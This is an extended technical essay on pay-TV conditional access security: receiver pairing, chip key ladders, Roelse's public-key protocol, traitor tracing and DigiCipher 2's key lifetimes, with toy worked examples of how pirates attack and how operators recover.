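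The cost of reproducing a design can protect it even when attackers know what they are looking for. Sony's PlayStation 2, released in 2000, used a simple protocol to recognise approved accessories, with part of the circuitry inside the console's graphics chip. According to Anderson, rival accessory makers took several years and spent millions of dollars to catch up. In the previous edition of his book, he wrote that breaking a good smart card could take a year and more than $1 million, with no certainty of success. That estimate fits the long life of the pay-TV cards in use at the time much better than Kuhn's prediction that pirates would reverse-engineer any chip within weeks. However, Anderson attributes much of the fall in pay-TV losses to legal action, so the custom circuits can explain only part of the fall.

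This protection weakens as the tools improve. By 2020, laboratories in China were charging about 30 cents a gate to reverse-engineer a chip, so a complete simulation of a typical card with 100,000 gates cost about $30,000. This is not directly comparable with the earlier $1 million, because the simulation does not include the secrets in the card's memory. But in 2016 researchers found a way to read nearly all of a typical card's memory with an electron microscope.

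Once a pirate has the simulation, the main cost of copying another card of the same type is reading that card's memory. Kuhn was too pessimistic about how long custom chips could resist pirates, but falling costs strengthen his case for planning how to change the keys after a breach.

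## Tying each card to one receiver

Even a card that is hard to copy has to give the control word to a receiver, and pirates can redistribute it from there. Pay-TV companies responded by pairing each card with a single receiver, so that the card's output would be useless anywhere else. Nagravision, DirecTV and Sony filed US patent applications for versions of this idea between 2000 and 2002. *Mechanism for protecting the transfer of digital content* (Candelore, 2013) describes Sony's version.

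### Comparing numbers and encrypting control words

In the simplest form of pairing, the operator stores the receiver's serial number in the card. The receiver's software compares it with the receiver's own number and refuses to show the channel if they differ. This stops a subscriber from lending the card to a neighbour with an ordinary receiver. But the card still sends out readable control words, so anyone who changes the software to skip the comparison can still watch the channel.

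In the stronger form of pairing, the card encrypts each control word using a pairing key shared with only one receiver's chip. Changing another receiver's program to skip a check doesn't give it the key it needs to decrypt the control words.

*Mechanism of matching between a receiver and a security module* (Kudelski and Sasselli, 2009), a Nagravision patent, uses both encryption and a comparison of numbers. The encryption provides the security. The numbers are compared because decrypting with the wrong key produces nearly random data, which might damage the receiver or the equipment connected to it.

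The security of pairing also depends on where the receiver decrypts the control word. In *Method and apparatus for controlling paired operation of a conditional access module*, a DirecTV patent application, Kahn and Levy (2005) describe an older "weak" pairing in which the card encrypted the control word but the receiver's software decrypted it. Anyone who controlled that software could read the control words or substitute others. In their "strong" pairing, a security circuit in the chip decrypts the control word and writes it directly into the descrambler's memory, which no other part of the receiver can write to.

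### How the card and the chip get the same key

Kahn and Levy's design sets up a pairing like this:

1. Each receiver leaves the factory with a permanent secret in its chip, called the receiver key. Nobody can read it from outside, and the operator can look it up by the receiver's serial number.
2. The operator chooses a pairing key and makes a second copy of it, encrypted with the receiver key.
3. It broadcasts both copies inside an encrypted message to the card.
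4. The card opens the message, stores the pairing key and passes the encrypted copy to the receiver's chip.
5. The chip decrypts that copy with its receiver key and stores the result.

The pairing key therefore never crosses the link between card and receiver in readable form, even during set-up. The operator pairs a replacement card by sending another message of the same kind. No engineer has to visit and the receiver needs no return path, but the operator must know which card is going into which receiver.

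Operators lacked the bandwidth to encrypt every control word separately for each subscriber, so the card does the individual encryption in the subscriber's home. The broadcaster sends one ECM for everybody, plus separate messages to each card and receiver pair. Roelse considered these separate messages feasible because they are rarely needed.

In Kudelski and Sasselli's simpler version, the receiver's pairing key stays the same for life, and the operator sends that key to whichever card the subscriber has. If somebody extracts the key, a new card won't make that receiver secure again. In Kahn and Levy's version, the operator can issue a new pairing key after a card has been compromised, as long as the receiver key is still secret.

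### One control word in two homes

Suppose households A and B are watching the same channel, so their cards receive the same ECM. For simplicity, let the control word be a number from 0 to 999, and let each card encrypt it by adding its pairing key and dropping any thousands digit.

| | Household A | Household B |
|---|---|---|
| Control word the card works out from the ECM | 412 | 412 |
| Pairing key | 305 | 850 |
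| Number that crosses the link | 717 | 262 |
| Control word the chip recovers | 412 | 412 |

Someone intercepting household A's link sees 717, and a different number when the control word changes. If they send 717 to household B's receiver, its chip subtracts 850 and gets 867, the wrong control word, so the picture stays scrambled.

Simple addition would be insecure in practice. The control word is the same for every subscriber, so a pirate might well learn it from another home, and anyone who knew both 412 and 717 could subtract to find household A's pairing key. Kahn and Levy suggested the Advanced Encryption Standard (AES), a widely used cipher. With AES, someone who knows both the control word and its encrypted form still has no practical way to find the key.

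### Testing pairing against pirates

Moving household A's card to household B's receiver fails for the same reason as sending 717 there.

Copying the card also does little for a pirate who wants to sell copies to people with genuine receivers. An exact copy of household A's card contains the key 305 and works only in household A's receiver, so the pirate would need a different pairing key for every customer. But pairing does not protect the card's other secrets, and someone who has extracted those can still work out 412 from the broadcast.

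Tapping the link between card and receiver doesn't help other viewers as long as the pairing key stays secret. Rambus' *Protecting Pay TV with CryptoFirewall Security Cores* (2015) warns that a single stolen pairing key can turn the tap into a continuing supply of control words for many pirate viewers. Pirates can also choose which receiver to attack, so the operator's security depends on the weakest model still in use. Rambus was selling a replacement for pairing keys, but the point about the weakest model holds regardless.

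Pirates need a working descrambler as well as the control word, and every genuine receiver contains a descrambler. A pirate who has learned the control word 412 might therefore try to inject it into household B's receiver. The chip will subtract 850 from whatever arrives, so the pirate would have to send 262, and can't work out that number without household B's key.

This protection works only if the pirate doesn't know the pairing key. If the receiver used public-key encryption, where anyone may know the encryption key, a pirate could encrypt a stolen control word for any receiver. Roelse's protocol uses public keys, so it also requires a digital signature from the operator when the longer-lived keys are set up and makes the control word depend on the operator's public key.

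However, a receiver sometimes has to accept unencrypted control words. Kahn and Levy note, for example, that a new customer should be able to watch promotional channels before the operator has activated the card. Some receivers might also reach customers before cards that support strong pairing were available. If software could turn off the chip's pairing requirement, a pirate could change the software and inject control words on any channel.

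Kahn and Levy prevented this by making the instruction part of the control word. On a channel that requires pairing, the station sets one bit of the control word, the pairing flag, to 1. If a control word arrives unencrypted with the flag set to 1, the chip changes the flag before using the control word, which makes it wrong. The pirate can't get around this by changing the flag to 0 first, because the station scrambled the programme with the flag set to 1.

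They used a similar method to retire old pairing keys. Each pairing key includes a generation number, and the chip copies some bits of that number into the control word. A chip with an outdated pairing key copies in the wrong bits and cannot descramble the channel. Copying in known bits makes the control word slightly easier to guess. Using four bits would allow 16 generations, but those bits and the flag would leave the control word with five fewer unpredictable bits. Kahn and Levy thought an attack on this weakness extremely unlikely because control words change so often. They also suggested varying the flag at random, so that some control words would enforce pairing and others would keep nearly their full strength.

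The operator can't enforce any of this until its customers have suitable equipment. As long as it leaves the flag off to keep older equipment working, the newer chips will also accept unencrypted control words.

### Devices that descramble by themselves

A pirate can avoid all these checks by using a device with its own descrambler. Household B's genuine chip will not accept 412 on a channel that requires pairing, but the pirate's device can use 412 directly. Pairing changes how the control word travels from household A's card to its chip. The station still scrambles the picture with 412 for everybody, so any device that receives 412 in time can descramble the picture.

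In Europe, digital television's designers tried to make such devices hard to build. Farncombe's *Towards a Replacement for the DVB Common Scrambling Algorithm* (2009), a white paper from a British consultancy, explains how this went wrong. The Digital Video Broadcasting (DVB) consortium, which sets technical standards, had chosen one scrambling algorithm for all its members and meant it to be too demanding to run as software. Only companies that signed a confidentiality agreement could see the algorithm. DVB did not require operators to protect control words on their way from the card, because it assumed a stolen one would expire before anyone could use it elsewhere.

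By 2009 the algorithm was publicly known, websites claimed to offer free programs that ran it, and broadband was fast enough to deliver control words in time. Pirates didn't need those programs, because every DVB receiver, including those sold in shops, contained the algorithm. Farncombe found a website selling control words, from £20 a month, to owners of the Dreambox, a satellite receiver that was legal to make.

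DVB had already specified a newer algorithm that was harder to imitate in software. Roelse thought this and licensing made unauthorised descramblers difficult to use. Farncombe was less hopeful, since an operator would have to replace all its receivers before relying on the new algorithm, and by then pirates would probably be selling compatible devices. Farncombe wanted each operator to be able to use its own secret settings for the algorithm, so that a box made for one operator would not work with another's broadcasts.

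Farncombe advised operators on security, so it had a commercial interest in warning that piracy might "explode". But its technical argument fits what happened to DISH. The free-to-air receivers that imitated DISH cards did the work of both card and receiver, so they needed neither a genuine card nor its pairing key. Pairing could not have stopped them, so it is a poor explanation for why the DISH clones disappeared in 2009.

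Pairing can reduce the supply of control words to such devices, but only if every receiver keeps its control words secret, because a single receiver that leaks can supply all the pirates. Security Explorations, a company that researches security flaws, reports in *Digital satellite TV platform* that it could extract readable control words from two models of receiver chip despite their pairing. Pairing also can't stop subscribers from streaming the decrypted picture. Operators have to rely on methods such as watermarks that help trace the source, according to TV Technology's *Cardless security brings battleground inside the chip*.

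### Broken, second-hand and locked receivers

When a receiver breaks, the subscriber's card won't work properly in a new one until the operator pairs the two. Repairs can cause the same problem. Kudelski and Sasselli note that replacing the descrambling chip destroys the pairing, even if the rest of the receiver stays the same.

Changing the pairing keys can also cut off people who have paid, if their receiver missed the message, for example because it was switched off. Kahn and Levy expected this to cause trouble for customer service. They proposed enforcing the new keys on a few channels at a time and showing an on-screen error message when a receiver lacked the right key.

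Some customers need to use a card in several receivers. For a school, Kudelski and Sasselli suggested giving a group of receivers the same pairing key, so that any of the school's cards would work in any of them. However, a key stolen from one receiver would then work for the whole group.

Pairing also affects the second-hand market, because a used receiver is of little use for pay-TV unless the operator agrees to pair it with the buyer's card. Kahn and Levy listed revoking a customer's right to use a receiver among the reasons for changing its pairing key. Operators can use this against customers who stop paying, but they can also use it to block a legitimate sale.

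Regulators have mostly objected that a receiver bought for one operator's service often won't work with another's, a broader problem of which pairing is only one possible cause. In India, the telecoms regulator TRAI (2019) proposed in a draft regulation that operators must pair each receiver with its card to keep channels secure. But TRAI also wanted to make it easier for customers to change operator. In its *Pre consultation paper on interoperability*, it objected that subscribers had to buy a new receiver each time they switched, which it attributed to a mixture of technical, commercial and market reasons.

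In April 2020 TRAI recommended that cable receivers work with any cable operator and satellite receivers with any satellite operator. It argued that locked receivers took away customers' freedom to switch and held back innovation, according to Zee News' *TRAI recommends mandatory interoperability of set top boxes* (2020). Satellite operators' licences already required their receivers to support a plug-in module for this purpose, but Digital TV News' *TRAI issues recommendations on set-top box interoperability* (2020) reported that in practice the receivers were still not readily interchangeable.

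The main argument against open receivers is that they may be less secure or more expensive. TRAI acknowledged this difficulty, saying in an account published by Broadcast and CableSat that the main challenges were to protect content and prevent piracy while keeping receivers flexible and affordable.

The FCC, the US communications regulator, tried to deal with this by separating the security device from the rest of the receiver. It wanted other companies to be able to sell cable receivers while cable operators kept control of security. In 2003 it adopted standards for the CableCARD, a security device that the operator supplies for use in a receiver bought elsewhere.

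Customers with their own receivers still depended on the operator's help. Some channels required an extra adapter, and customers complained that the adapters failed and that support staff barely knew about them. In a 2010 order, the FCC told cable operators to give these customers satisfactory access to every scheduled channel in their package. It also banned operators from charging service fees on customers' own receivers that they did not charge on rented ones. The adapter complaints suggest that a separate security device is not enough to make customers independent of the operator, though they had nothing to do with pairing.

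European rules meant to restrain the dominant security suppliers ended up helping them. DVB's common algorithm was supposed to let people buy a single receiver and let operators change security suppliers, for example after a hack. But the standard did not protect control words inside the receiver, so suppliers had to arrange that themselves. According to Farncombe, the largest suppliers could get chipmakers to add storage for secret keys, while smaller ones usually had to use standard chips.

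Pairing doesn't have to lock a receiver to one operator for life. Under Roelse's protocol, each operator can set up its own keys with the same chip, without trusting other operators or sharing secrets with them. In principle, a subscriber could then keep the receiver when changing operators. But the new operator would have to accept a receiver it had not chosen, and an insecure one could leak the control words for all of that operator's channels.

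## Key ladders inside the receiver's chip

In Kahn and Levy's version of pairing, the receiver's chip uses a permanent secret to decrypt the pairing key, then uses the pairing key to decrypt the control word. A chain of decryptions like this is called a key ladder. The ladder runs in fixed circuits. The receiver's software can supply the encrypted keys, but it can't read the decrypted control word.

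The largest security suppliers had arranged for chipmakers to store their secret keys. ETSI wanted any receiver to work with any network, whichever company supplied the network's security. Its *K-LAD Functional Specification* (2010) set out a public ladder based on a design that some receivers already used. *Open Media Security (OMS) Root Key Derivation Profiles and Test Vectors* (2018), from SCTE, the American society of cable engineers, supplies formulas that ETSI had left unspecified.

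### The secret set at manufacture

Each chip leaves the factory with a unique root key of at least 16 bytes, which ETSI calls the secret chipset key, or SCK. The manufacturer writes it into memory that nobody can normally read or change afterwards. The chip stores the key in a disguised form and restores it when needed, so someone who managed to read the memory would still have to work out how to undo the disguise. The chip also has an 8-byte public number, readable by software, that identifies the manufacturer, the model and the individual chip.

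The simplest ladder starts directly from the SCK, and ETSI allowed this in early chips. But then the security supplier has to know the SCK. Roelse (2013) explains the risk in a patent application, *Control Word Protection*. Chipmakers typically gave the supplier a list of serial numbers with the secret key for each. If the operator later switched to a competitor, the old supplier could publish the list and ruin the security of receivers that the competitor now had to protect.

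ETSI's solution was for the chip to calculate a different key for each supplier. Every supplier has a public vendor number, V. The chip also contains a second secret, the mask key M, which several chip models may share. If E(k; x) means x encrypted with the key k, one version of SCTE's calculation is

SCK_V = E(SCK; V)

Seed_V = E(M; V)

K3 = E(SCK_V; Seed_V) ⊕ Seed_V

The symbol ⊕ means comparing two numbers bit by bit and writing a 1 wherever they differ. This operation makes the last step hard to reverse. The result, K3, is the supplier's key for that chip. ETSI also calls K3 a root key because it is at the top of the ladder that the supplier uses. A supplier that knows its own K3 for a chip still can't work out the SCK or another supplier's K3.

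Somebody outside the chip must know the SCK and the mask key to calculate each supplier's list. ETSI expected an industry licensing authority to handle such matters and to decide how well the chips had to resist attack. These are large gaps in what ETSI specified, because the ladder is only as secure as the chips and the records of their keys.

SCTE discourages chipmakers from following ETSI's specification alone, because that specification lets them calculate K3 with an undisclosed algorithm. SCTE is worried about hidden patents and incompatible chips, not about whether secret algorithms are less secure.

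Chip designers still derive keys this way. OpenTitan is an open-source design for a security chip. Its *Identities and Root Keys* document describes a root key that the manufacturer installs and software cannot see. The chip combines this key with several other values, including a hash of its built-in start-up code, to calculate the next key. A chip with different start-up code would therefore get a different key.

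### From the supplier's key to the control word

The sender encrypts a key called K2 with K3, another called K1 with K2, and the control word with K1. The chip reverses this. If D(k; x) means x decrypted with the key k, and the sender's three encrypted values are EK2, EK1 and ECW, the chip calculates

K2 = D(K3; EK2)

K1 = D(K2; EK1)

CW = D(K1; ECW)

The receiver's main processor delivers the three encrypted values. The control word then goes straight from the ladder to the descrambler.

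Real chips use AES or an older cipher called Triple DES. In this simplified version, every key is a number from 0 to 999, and the chip decrypts a number by subtracting twice the key, then adding 1,000 as needed to return to that range. The sender wants chip 1 to use the control word 412, so it sends 913, 820 and 664. Someone feeds the same three numbers to chip 2, which is the same model but has a different SCK.

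| | Chip 1 | Chip 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Supplier's key K3 | 283 | 905 |
| K2, from 913 | 347 | 103 |
| K1, from 820 | 126 | 614 |
| Control word, from 664 | 412 | 436 |
| Authentication key A, from K2 | 653 | 897 |
| Answer to the challenge 200 | 894 | 406 |

Software in the first receiver handles 913, 820 and 664, but never sees 347, 126 or 412. A pirate can copy the three encrypted numbers and send them to the second receiver, but its chip will calculate the wrong control word. (SCTE publishes a full set of real values so that engineers can test their chips. Its sample SCK, read as text, is "welcometomyparty".)

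The intermediate keys can also save bandwidth. An operator can give many chips the same K2, encrypted separately for each one, and then send them all a new K1 or control word in a single broadcast message. But that message works in every chip that still has the shared K2, so the operator has to change K2 to exclude any of them.

The International Telecommunication Union (ITU), the UN's telecoms agency, has standardised similar designs. *Downloadable conditional access system for unidirectional networks* (ITU, 2022) and *Downloadable conditional access system for bidirectional networks* (ITU, 2020) both include a three-level ladder. Under the 2022 standard, which covers one-way networks, a receiver can change to a new conditional access system by downloading software. That standard also defines functions for locating the receiver with China's Beidou navigation satellites and calculating a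 distance, presumably so that an operator can tell when a receiver has moved.

### Checking which chip is answering

The last two rows of the table show how a chip can prove its identity. The chip calculates an authentication key by decrypting K2 with itself:

A = D(K2; K2)

It then uses A to answer a challenge, which is a number that the sender has not used before:

response = D(A; challenge)

To check a chip, the sender reads its public number and looks up its K3. It sends K2 encrypted with that K3, along with a fresh challenge, and compares the chip's answer with its own calculation. In the toy example, chip 1 returns the correct answer, 894, while chip 2 returns 406 and fails the check. Replaying a recorded answer doesn't work because the challenge is new each time. VideoCrypt's decoders lacked this protection.

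The chip needs the separate key A because, if it answered challenges with K2, software could submit the encrypted K1 as a challenge, and the chip would decrypt it and return K1. In the toy example, sending 820 would return 126. With A, the chip returns 514 instead, which is useless to an attacker.

A correct answer proves only that the device has the right keys, so a computer with a copy of the chip's K3 would also pass. A satellite broadcaster usually has no way to receive the answer, in which case the check has to happen in the home, for example between the card and the chip. ETSI also allowed the chip to use A in the other direction, to check that a message really came from the sender.

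### When the supplier's list leaks

This ladder works only if somebody outside the chip has a copy of its keys. A pirate who obtains a supplier's list of K3 values doesn't need to open any chips. With one paid subscription, the pirate can decrypt the messages sent to the subscribed receiver's chip and extract the control words. They can also encrypt those control words for any other chip on the list, so that genuine receivers show channels their owners have not paid for.

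Such a leak is quite plausible. Anderson gives the example of a pay-TV operator's master keys being found on a used PC. That case involved an older kind of system, but the records for a key ladder are no easier to protect.

The operator may be able to recover if only one supplier's list has leaked. ETSI designed the ladder so that an operator could change network-specific inputs, such as the vendor number, after the receiver is in the customer's home. Whoever holds the SCKs could calculate a new list of K3 values for a new vendor number, and anyone who had only the old list could not decrypt control words encrypted using the new one.

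However, changing the vendor number might not stop pirates from feeding stolen control words to genuine receivers. The vendor number affects K3, but the control word is the same whichever K3 the sender used to deliver it. If a pirate could switch a receiver back to the old vendor number, the chip would again accept control words encrypted with the leaked keys. For the same reason, a leak from one supplier could harm another supplier whose customers have the same chips. A chipmaker would need extra protection to prevent this.

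If the SCKs and mask keys leak, changing the vendor number is pointless because the pirates can calculate the new K3 values too. The operator can't change an SCK without replacing the chip, which means replacing the receiver.

### Roelse's protocol

Public-key encryption is an obvious way to avoid keeping these lists. Each chip would have a private key, and the manufacturer would publish the matching public key. Anybody could then encrypt a message that only that chip could decrypt. Nobody outside the chip would need a copy of its private key, so a stolen list would be useless.

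But a pirate can also use the public key to encrypt a stolen control word, so the chip has to check who sent the message. Roelse's patent application describes two standard methods: the chip could share a secret with the sender, or it could contain the public key of an authority that approves messages. In both cases, somebody outside the chip has to guard a secret that matches a permanent value inside it. Roelse adds that chipmakers don't want this responsibility because they could be liable if something went wrong.

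Roelse's protocol does without such a secret. It works like this, where A is the sender (the operator's system) and B is a chip:

1. Chip B has a private key, SK_B. A trusted party records the matching public key, PK_B, and vouches for it to senders.
2. Sender A makes its own key pair for digital signatures. It signs messages with the private key SK_A, and anyone can check them with the public key PK_A.
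3. The sender chooses a long-term key, LK_B, and encrypts it with PK_B. It adds the chip's identity and signs the result.
4. The chip receives this message and PK_A. It checks the signature and the identity, then uses SK_B to decrypt LK_B.
5. For each new control word, the sender picks a random number r and calculates K = h(r || PK_A). Here h is a hash function and || means joining two values end to end. The sender scrambles the programme with K.
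6. The chip receives r encrypted with LK_B, decrypts it and calculates the same K.

As with pairing, the sender has to message each receiver separately only when it sets up or changes the long-term key. It sends r in an ordinary ECM, and the subscriber's card, or software doing the same job, encrypts r with LK_B for the chip. Roelse therefore expected the protocol to need about as much bandwidth as existing systems. The chip does the slow public-key calculations only when LK_B changes.

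### Why the control word depends on the sender's key

Step 4 seems to have a flaw. The chip has no list of approved senders, so it will check a signature with whatever public key it receives. A pirate can make a key pair, SK_X and PK_X, choose a long-term key and encrypt it for somebody else's chip. If the pirate signs the message with SK_X and supplies PK_X, the chip will accept it.

Suppose the pirate has also learned both r and the control word from a paid subscription, and now sends r to that chip. The chip will calculate

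h(r || PK_X) instead of h(r || PK_A)

If the correct control word is 412, the chip might get 958. The picture stays scrambled even though the pirate gave the chip the right r and the chip accepted the signature.

The pirate could supply PK_A instead, but would then need a message signed with SK_A, which should be impossible to forge in practice. A genuine message the sender once made for that chip would pass the check, but it contains a long-term key that the pirate doesn't know, so the pirate couldn't encrypt r correctly.

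The remaining option is to look for a different r that gives 412 when combined with PK_X. A good hash function makes this impractical. A short control word makes the search easier, but it should still take about as many guesses as finding the control word itself by trial and error.

Changing the condition gives the wrong key, so a pirate gains nothing by skipping a check. The same is true of Kahn and Levy's pairing flag and Cryptography Research's list of authorised cards, but Roelse's version has the advantage that the chip doesn't need to know in advance which senders are legitimate.

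ETSI's *Embedded Common Interface (ECI) for exchangeable CA/DRM solutions* (2017) turned the protocol into a full specification, which ITU (2020) then adopted. The chip uses 2,048-bit RSA for the public-key steps, 128-bit AES for the others, and SHA-256 for hashing.

ETSI added usage rules to the values that the chip hashes. The rules state, for example, whether the chip may use the control word to decrypt a programme, to encrypt one (as when making a protected recording), or both. If software changes the rules before they reach the ladder, the chip calculates a different control word.

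The chip can also hash the public keys of up to 16 senders together. Several security suppliers, each with its own signing key, can then serve different receivers from the same broadcast. They still have to trust each other to some extent because they all know the control words.

ETSI requires the ladder and the descrambler to be on the same piece of silicon, and no other part of the receiver may have access to the control word. If the chip has another input for unencrypted control words, it must be possible to disable that input permanently. The 2017 design can also answer challenges, using an authentication key that it obtains with its private key. A sender can therefore check a chip's identity without holding any of the chip's permanent secrets.

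### Recovering without replacing receivers

Roelse argues that an operator using his protocol could recover even if pirates had stolen every secret outside the chips, including those held by the trusted party, the operator and the cards. He says an operator using the older designs would have to replace all its receivers. His employer had applied for a patent on the idea, but his claim about recovery follows from where each design keeps its secrets.

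| What leaks | ETSI's 2010 ladder | Roelse's protocol |
|---|---|---|
| One supplier's keys | The operator can move to new supplier keys, but pirates may still be able to use the old ones to feed control words to receivers | The operator makes a new signing key and new long-term keys |
| The trusted party's secrets | The operator has to replace the receivers | The trusted party makes a new signing key and vouches for the chips again |
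| The secrets of one chip | Pirates can use that chip | Pirates can use that chip |

The trusted party in Roelse's protocol uses a secret to sign certificates, each stating that a particular public key belongs to a particular chip. Anyone who stole the secret could make false certificates. But the chips contain nothing that depends on it, so the trusted party can replace it and issue new certificates for the same chips.

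The operator then starts again as if it were a new sender, with a new signing key pair and new long-term keys. The new public key changes the result of the hash. Long-term keys that pirates stole earlier came with signatures made using the old private key, so a chip that uses them will calculate the wrong control word. The 2010 ladder has no comparable protection against the use of old supplier keys.

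Roelse's claim about replacing all receivers applies to the worst case, in which the trusted party's secrets have also leaked. The 2010 ladder can recover at least partly from smaller leaks, so his protocol's advantage is smaller if the theft affects only one supplier.

Recovery would still take some work. In ETSI's 2017 version, each signed message contains 8 bytes of identity, 256 bytes of encrypted key and a 256-byte signature, 520 bytes in all. Ten million receivers would need 5.2 gigabytes of messages, which would take about half a day to send at one megabit a second. The operator would have to repeat the messages for receivers that were switched off and fix or replace any compromised cards, but this is much easier than replacing ten million receivers.

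### What Roelse assumes

The argument holds only if the encryption leaks no information about the keys or the messages, nobody can forge a signature, and the hash function behaves like a random one. The trusted party and the senders must also be able to make their own systems secure again, since new keys would be no use if the thieves still had access.

The trusted party's list of public keys must be accurate, but it doesn't have to be secret. A thief who could add a false entry might trick a sender into encrypting a long-term key for a pirate's computer. After a break-in, the trusted party would therefore need to restore the list from a reliable earlier copy. Restoring a backup would not fix a leaked SCK, because the key would no longer be secret.

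The chips' private keys must also stay secret from the day of manufacture. ETSI recommends that each chip generate its own key pair, so that nobody else ever has the private key. But a manufacturer may instead generate the keys elsewhere and load them into the chips, as long as it protects them on the way. If it keeps copies, it recreates the dangerous list that Roelse was trying to avoid.

Publishing the public keys creates a different risk. If someone found a practical way to break 2,048-bit RSA, they could calculate the private key of every chip on the list without touching any of them. The operator could not fix this with a broadcast message, because each chip's private key and RSA circuits are permanent.

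### When a pirate opens a chip

Roelse's recovery argument doesn't cover attacks on the chips themselves. A pirate who extracts the secrets of one subscriber's chip can calculate every control word that the subscription covers and send them to others. Other genuine receivers will reject these control words, for the reasons above. But a pirate device with its own descrambler bypasses the ladder, so it can use the control words immediately.

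The operator's best response is to find the compromised chip and cut it off. Roelse suggests traitor tracing, a way of identifying the source from what the pirates redistribute. In a simple version, the operator broadcasts a few seconds of a programme twice, with a different control word each time, and lets half the receivers open each copy. The control word that appears on the pirates' server shows which half contains the compromised chip. The operator then divides that half and repeats the test. If there is only one source, 24 rounds are enough to find it among ten million receivers.

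Pirates can make this harder by opening several chips and switching between them. The operator then needs more rounds and a better method of choosing who gets which control word. But a chip can't reveal control words for programmes that its subscription doesn't cover. This narrows the search and means pirates need paid subscriptions covering everything they want to redistribute.

Once the operator has identified the chip, it stops sending that chip new keys. The trusted party can also revoke the chip's certificate and warn other operators not to use it. The other receivers don't need to do anything, because the senders decide which chips get keys.

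A pirate can also open a chip to make it accept stolen control words. Roelse thinks such a chip may be impossible to identify, because it doesn't supply control words to anyone. But he argues that the pirate would have to attack each chip separately. This should make the method unattractive to a pirate who wants thousands of customers, particularly compared with a leaked list of K3 values, which compromises every receiver on the list at once.

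That reassurance no longer holds if an attack on one chip leads to a cheap method that works on every chip of the same model. Security Explorations, for instance, found that it could extract control words from two models of receiver chip that used an earlier kind of protection. If pirates could extract the private keys from every chip of a model this way, the operator would have to cut off every receiver with that chip and give paying customers new ones.

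## Changing keys often, with DigiCipher 2 as the worked case

An operator can cut off a compromised chip by withholding new keys, but this works only if the chip's existing keys expire. Pay-TV systems therefore replace most of their keys, some every few seconds and others about once a month.

DigiCipher 2 changes its shortest-lived keys unusually fast. The American company General Instrument developed it in the 1990s, while European companies were agreeing on the DVB standards. Cable companies across the United States and Canada used it, as did one of Canada's two satellite operators. Chris Gerlinsky, a Canadian who reverse-engineers chips for a living, eventually broke it. He described the work in *How Do I Crack Satellite and Cable Pay TV?* (2016) and in a longer talk at the 33C3 hacker conference later that year.

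### Why keys have different lifetimes

Someone who steals a short-lived key can't use it for long, but the station has to keep delivering replacements. Replacing the control word takes little bandwidth, because a single ECM serves every authorised viewer of a channel. Roelse says that DVB systems typically change the control word every 5 to 10 seconds. Tews, Wälde and Weiner (2011), in *Breaking DVB-CSA*, found changes every 7 to 10 seconds on the European satellite channels they monitored. Keys that the operator has to send to each subscriber separately take much more bandwidth to replace, so the operator changes them less often.

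DigiCipher 2 has four levels of key, all of them 56-bit keys for DES, a cipher from the 1970s. The working key serves as a control word.

| Key | Which boxes have it | How long it lasts | How the box gets it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seed keys (three) | One box | The life of the box | The manufacturer loads them into the chip |
| Category key | Every box with a subscription from that operator | Usually a month | The operator sends each box its own EMMs |
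| Program key | Boxes allowed to open that channel | A day, or one pay-per-view event | An ECM contains it, encrypted with the category key |
| Working key | Boxes allowed to open that channel | 133 milliseconds or 1 second | The chip calculates it |

The box has to get each new key in advance, or the picture would freeze at every key change. Every scrambled packet is marked "even" or "odd", and the box uses the even key while it replaces the odd one, then the reverse. DVB does the same. DigiCipher 2 also sends the next category key along with the current one, and the next program key shortly before the box needs it.

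Changing the category key gives the operator a reliable way to cut off people who have stopped paying. Blockers, which pirates used to remove Sky's switch-off messages, don't help against an expiring key, because the box must receive a message to keep working.

But according to Gerlinsky, many cable operators changed the category key much less than once a month, and some kept the same one for years. Bandwidth doesn't explain this very well. In his example, the messages that renew one box come to about 600 bytes, so a million boxes would need 600 megabytes. The cable system's separate data channel could send that in about 40 minutes if it carried nothing else. It also carries programme guides and software updates, and the operator has to repeat messages for boxes that were unplugged, but a month should be more than enough time. Perhaps these operators saw no piracy and so saw no reason to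 change the key more often.

Keeping the same category key for years weakens the system considerably. A box should stop decrypting channels when its subscription ends, but someone who had already copied its category key could keep watching on another device until the operator changed the key.

### How fast changes affect redistribution

A pirate who redistributes control words has to send every new one to every viewer. The data rate for one viewer is the length of the key divided by its lifetime:

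DVB: 64 bits ÷ 10 seconds = 6.4 bits a second

DigiCipher 2: 56 bits ÷ 0.133 seconds ≈ 420 bits a second

DigiCipher 2 therefore needs about 66 times as much data, but a 1990s dial-up modem could carry far more than the 420 bits a second it requires. Sending the keys to a thousand viewers would take 420 kilobits a second, plus some overhead for addressing the messages.

*Inhibiting Card Sharing Attacks* (Tunstall, Markantonakis and Mayes, 2006) proposed making card sharing impractical by increasing the bandwidth it needs. Faster key changes alone are a poor way to do this, because a station would have to change a 56-bit key almost 18,000 times a second to use just one megabit a second.

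Delay is a more serious problem for the pirate. When each control word lasts ten seconds, the pirate's server may have several seconds to deliver the next one, but when each key lasts 133 milliseconds, even a brief internet delay could make the key arrive too late for an ordinary receiver.

However, a pirate device could store the scrambled picture and wait for the key. A satellite signal in Gerlinsky's study carried up to 38 megabits a second, so storing five seconds of the whole signal would take about 24 megabytes. This was a lot of memory for a cheap box in the 1990s but not by the time of his study. VideoCrypt hobbyists had done much the same with video recorders, though they waited hours for the keys.

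Frequent key changes also don't help if the pirate can get a longer-lived key. DigiCipher 2's chip calculates each working key by encrypting a counter with the day's program key. The counter goes up by one at each change, and the station broadcasts it unencrypted. At 133 milliseconds per key, a channel uses about 650,000 working keys a day. Anyone who has the program key can calculate all of them, so a pirate would need to send viewers only one 56-bit number a day.

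Someone with the category key can decrypt the program keys for all of the operator's channels, and doesn't need to send viewers anything more until the category key changes.

| What the pirate sends | Average data rate for one viewer |
|---|---|
| Every working key for one channel | 420 bits a second |
| The program key for one channel | 56 bits a day |
| The category key for all channels | 56 bits a month, or less |

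VideoCrypt had a similar weakness. Its receiver combined each control word with a frame counter to get different cut points for every frame, according to *Attacks on Pay-TV*. Pirates never had to send the cut points, because any receiver could work them out from the shared control word.

The patent *Cascading Dynamic Crypto Periods* (2020) describes another way to change keys quickly without sending more messages. The station sends a control word with a set of functions, which the receiver uses to calculate several more control words before the next message is due. This method has the same limitation if a pirate can get the original control word and the functions.

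DigiCipher 2 therefore protected against redistribution mainly by keeping the program and category keys inside the chip. Gerlinsky wrote in his slides that handling the keys and decrypting the picture in a single chip made key sharing difficult, and in his talk he called it impossible. "Difficult" is more accurate, since he had extracted the keys himself.

### Finding control words by computation

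Changing keys often is much more useful against trial-and-error searches for the key. DVB's original cipher takes a 64-bit control word, but Tews and colleagues found that many stations used only 48 unpredictable bits. The fourth and eighth bytes were checksums, each the sum of the three bytes before it. The researchers didn't know whether this was part of DVB's confidential specification or a result of export restrictions on strong encryption.

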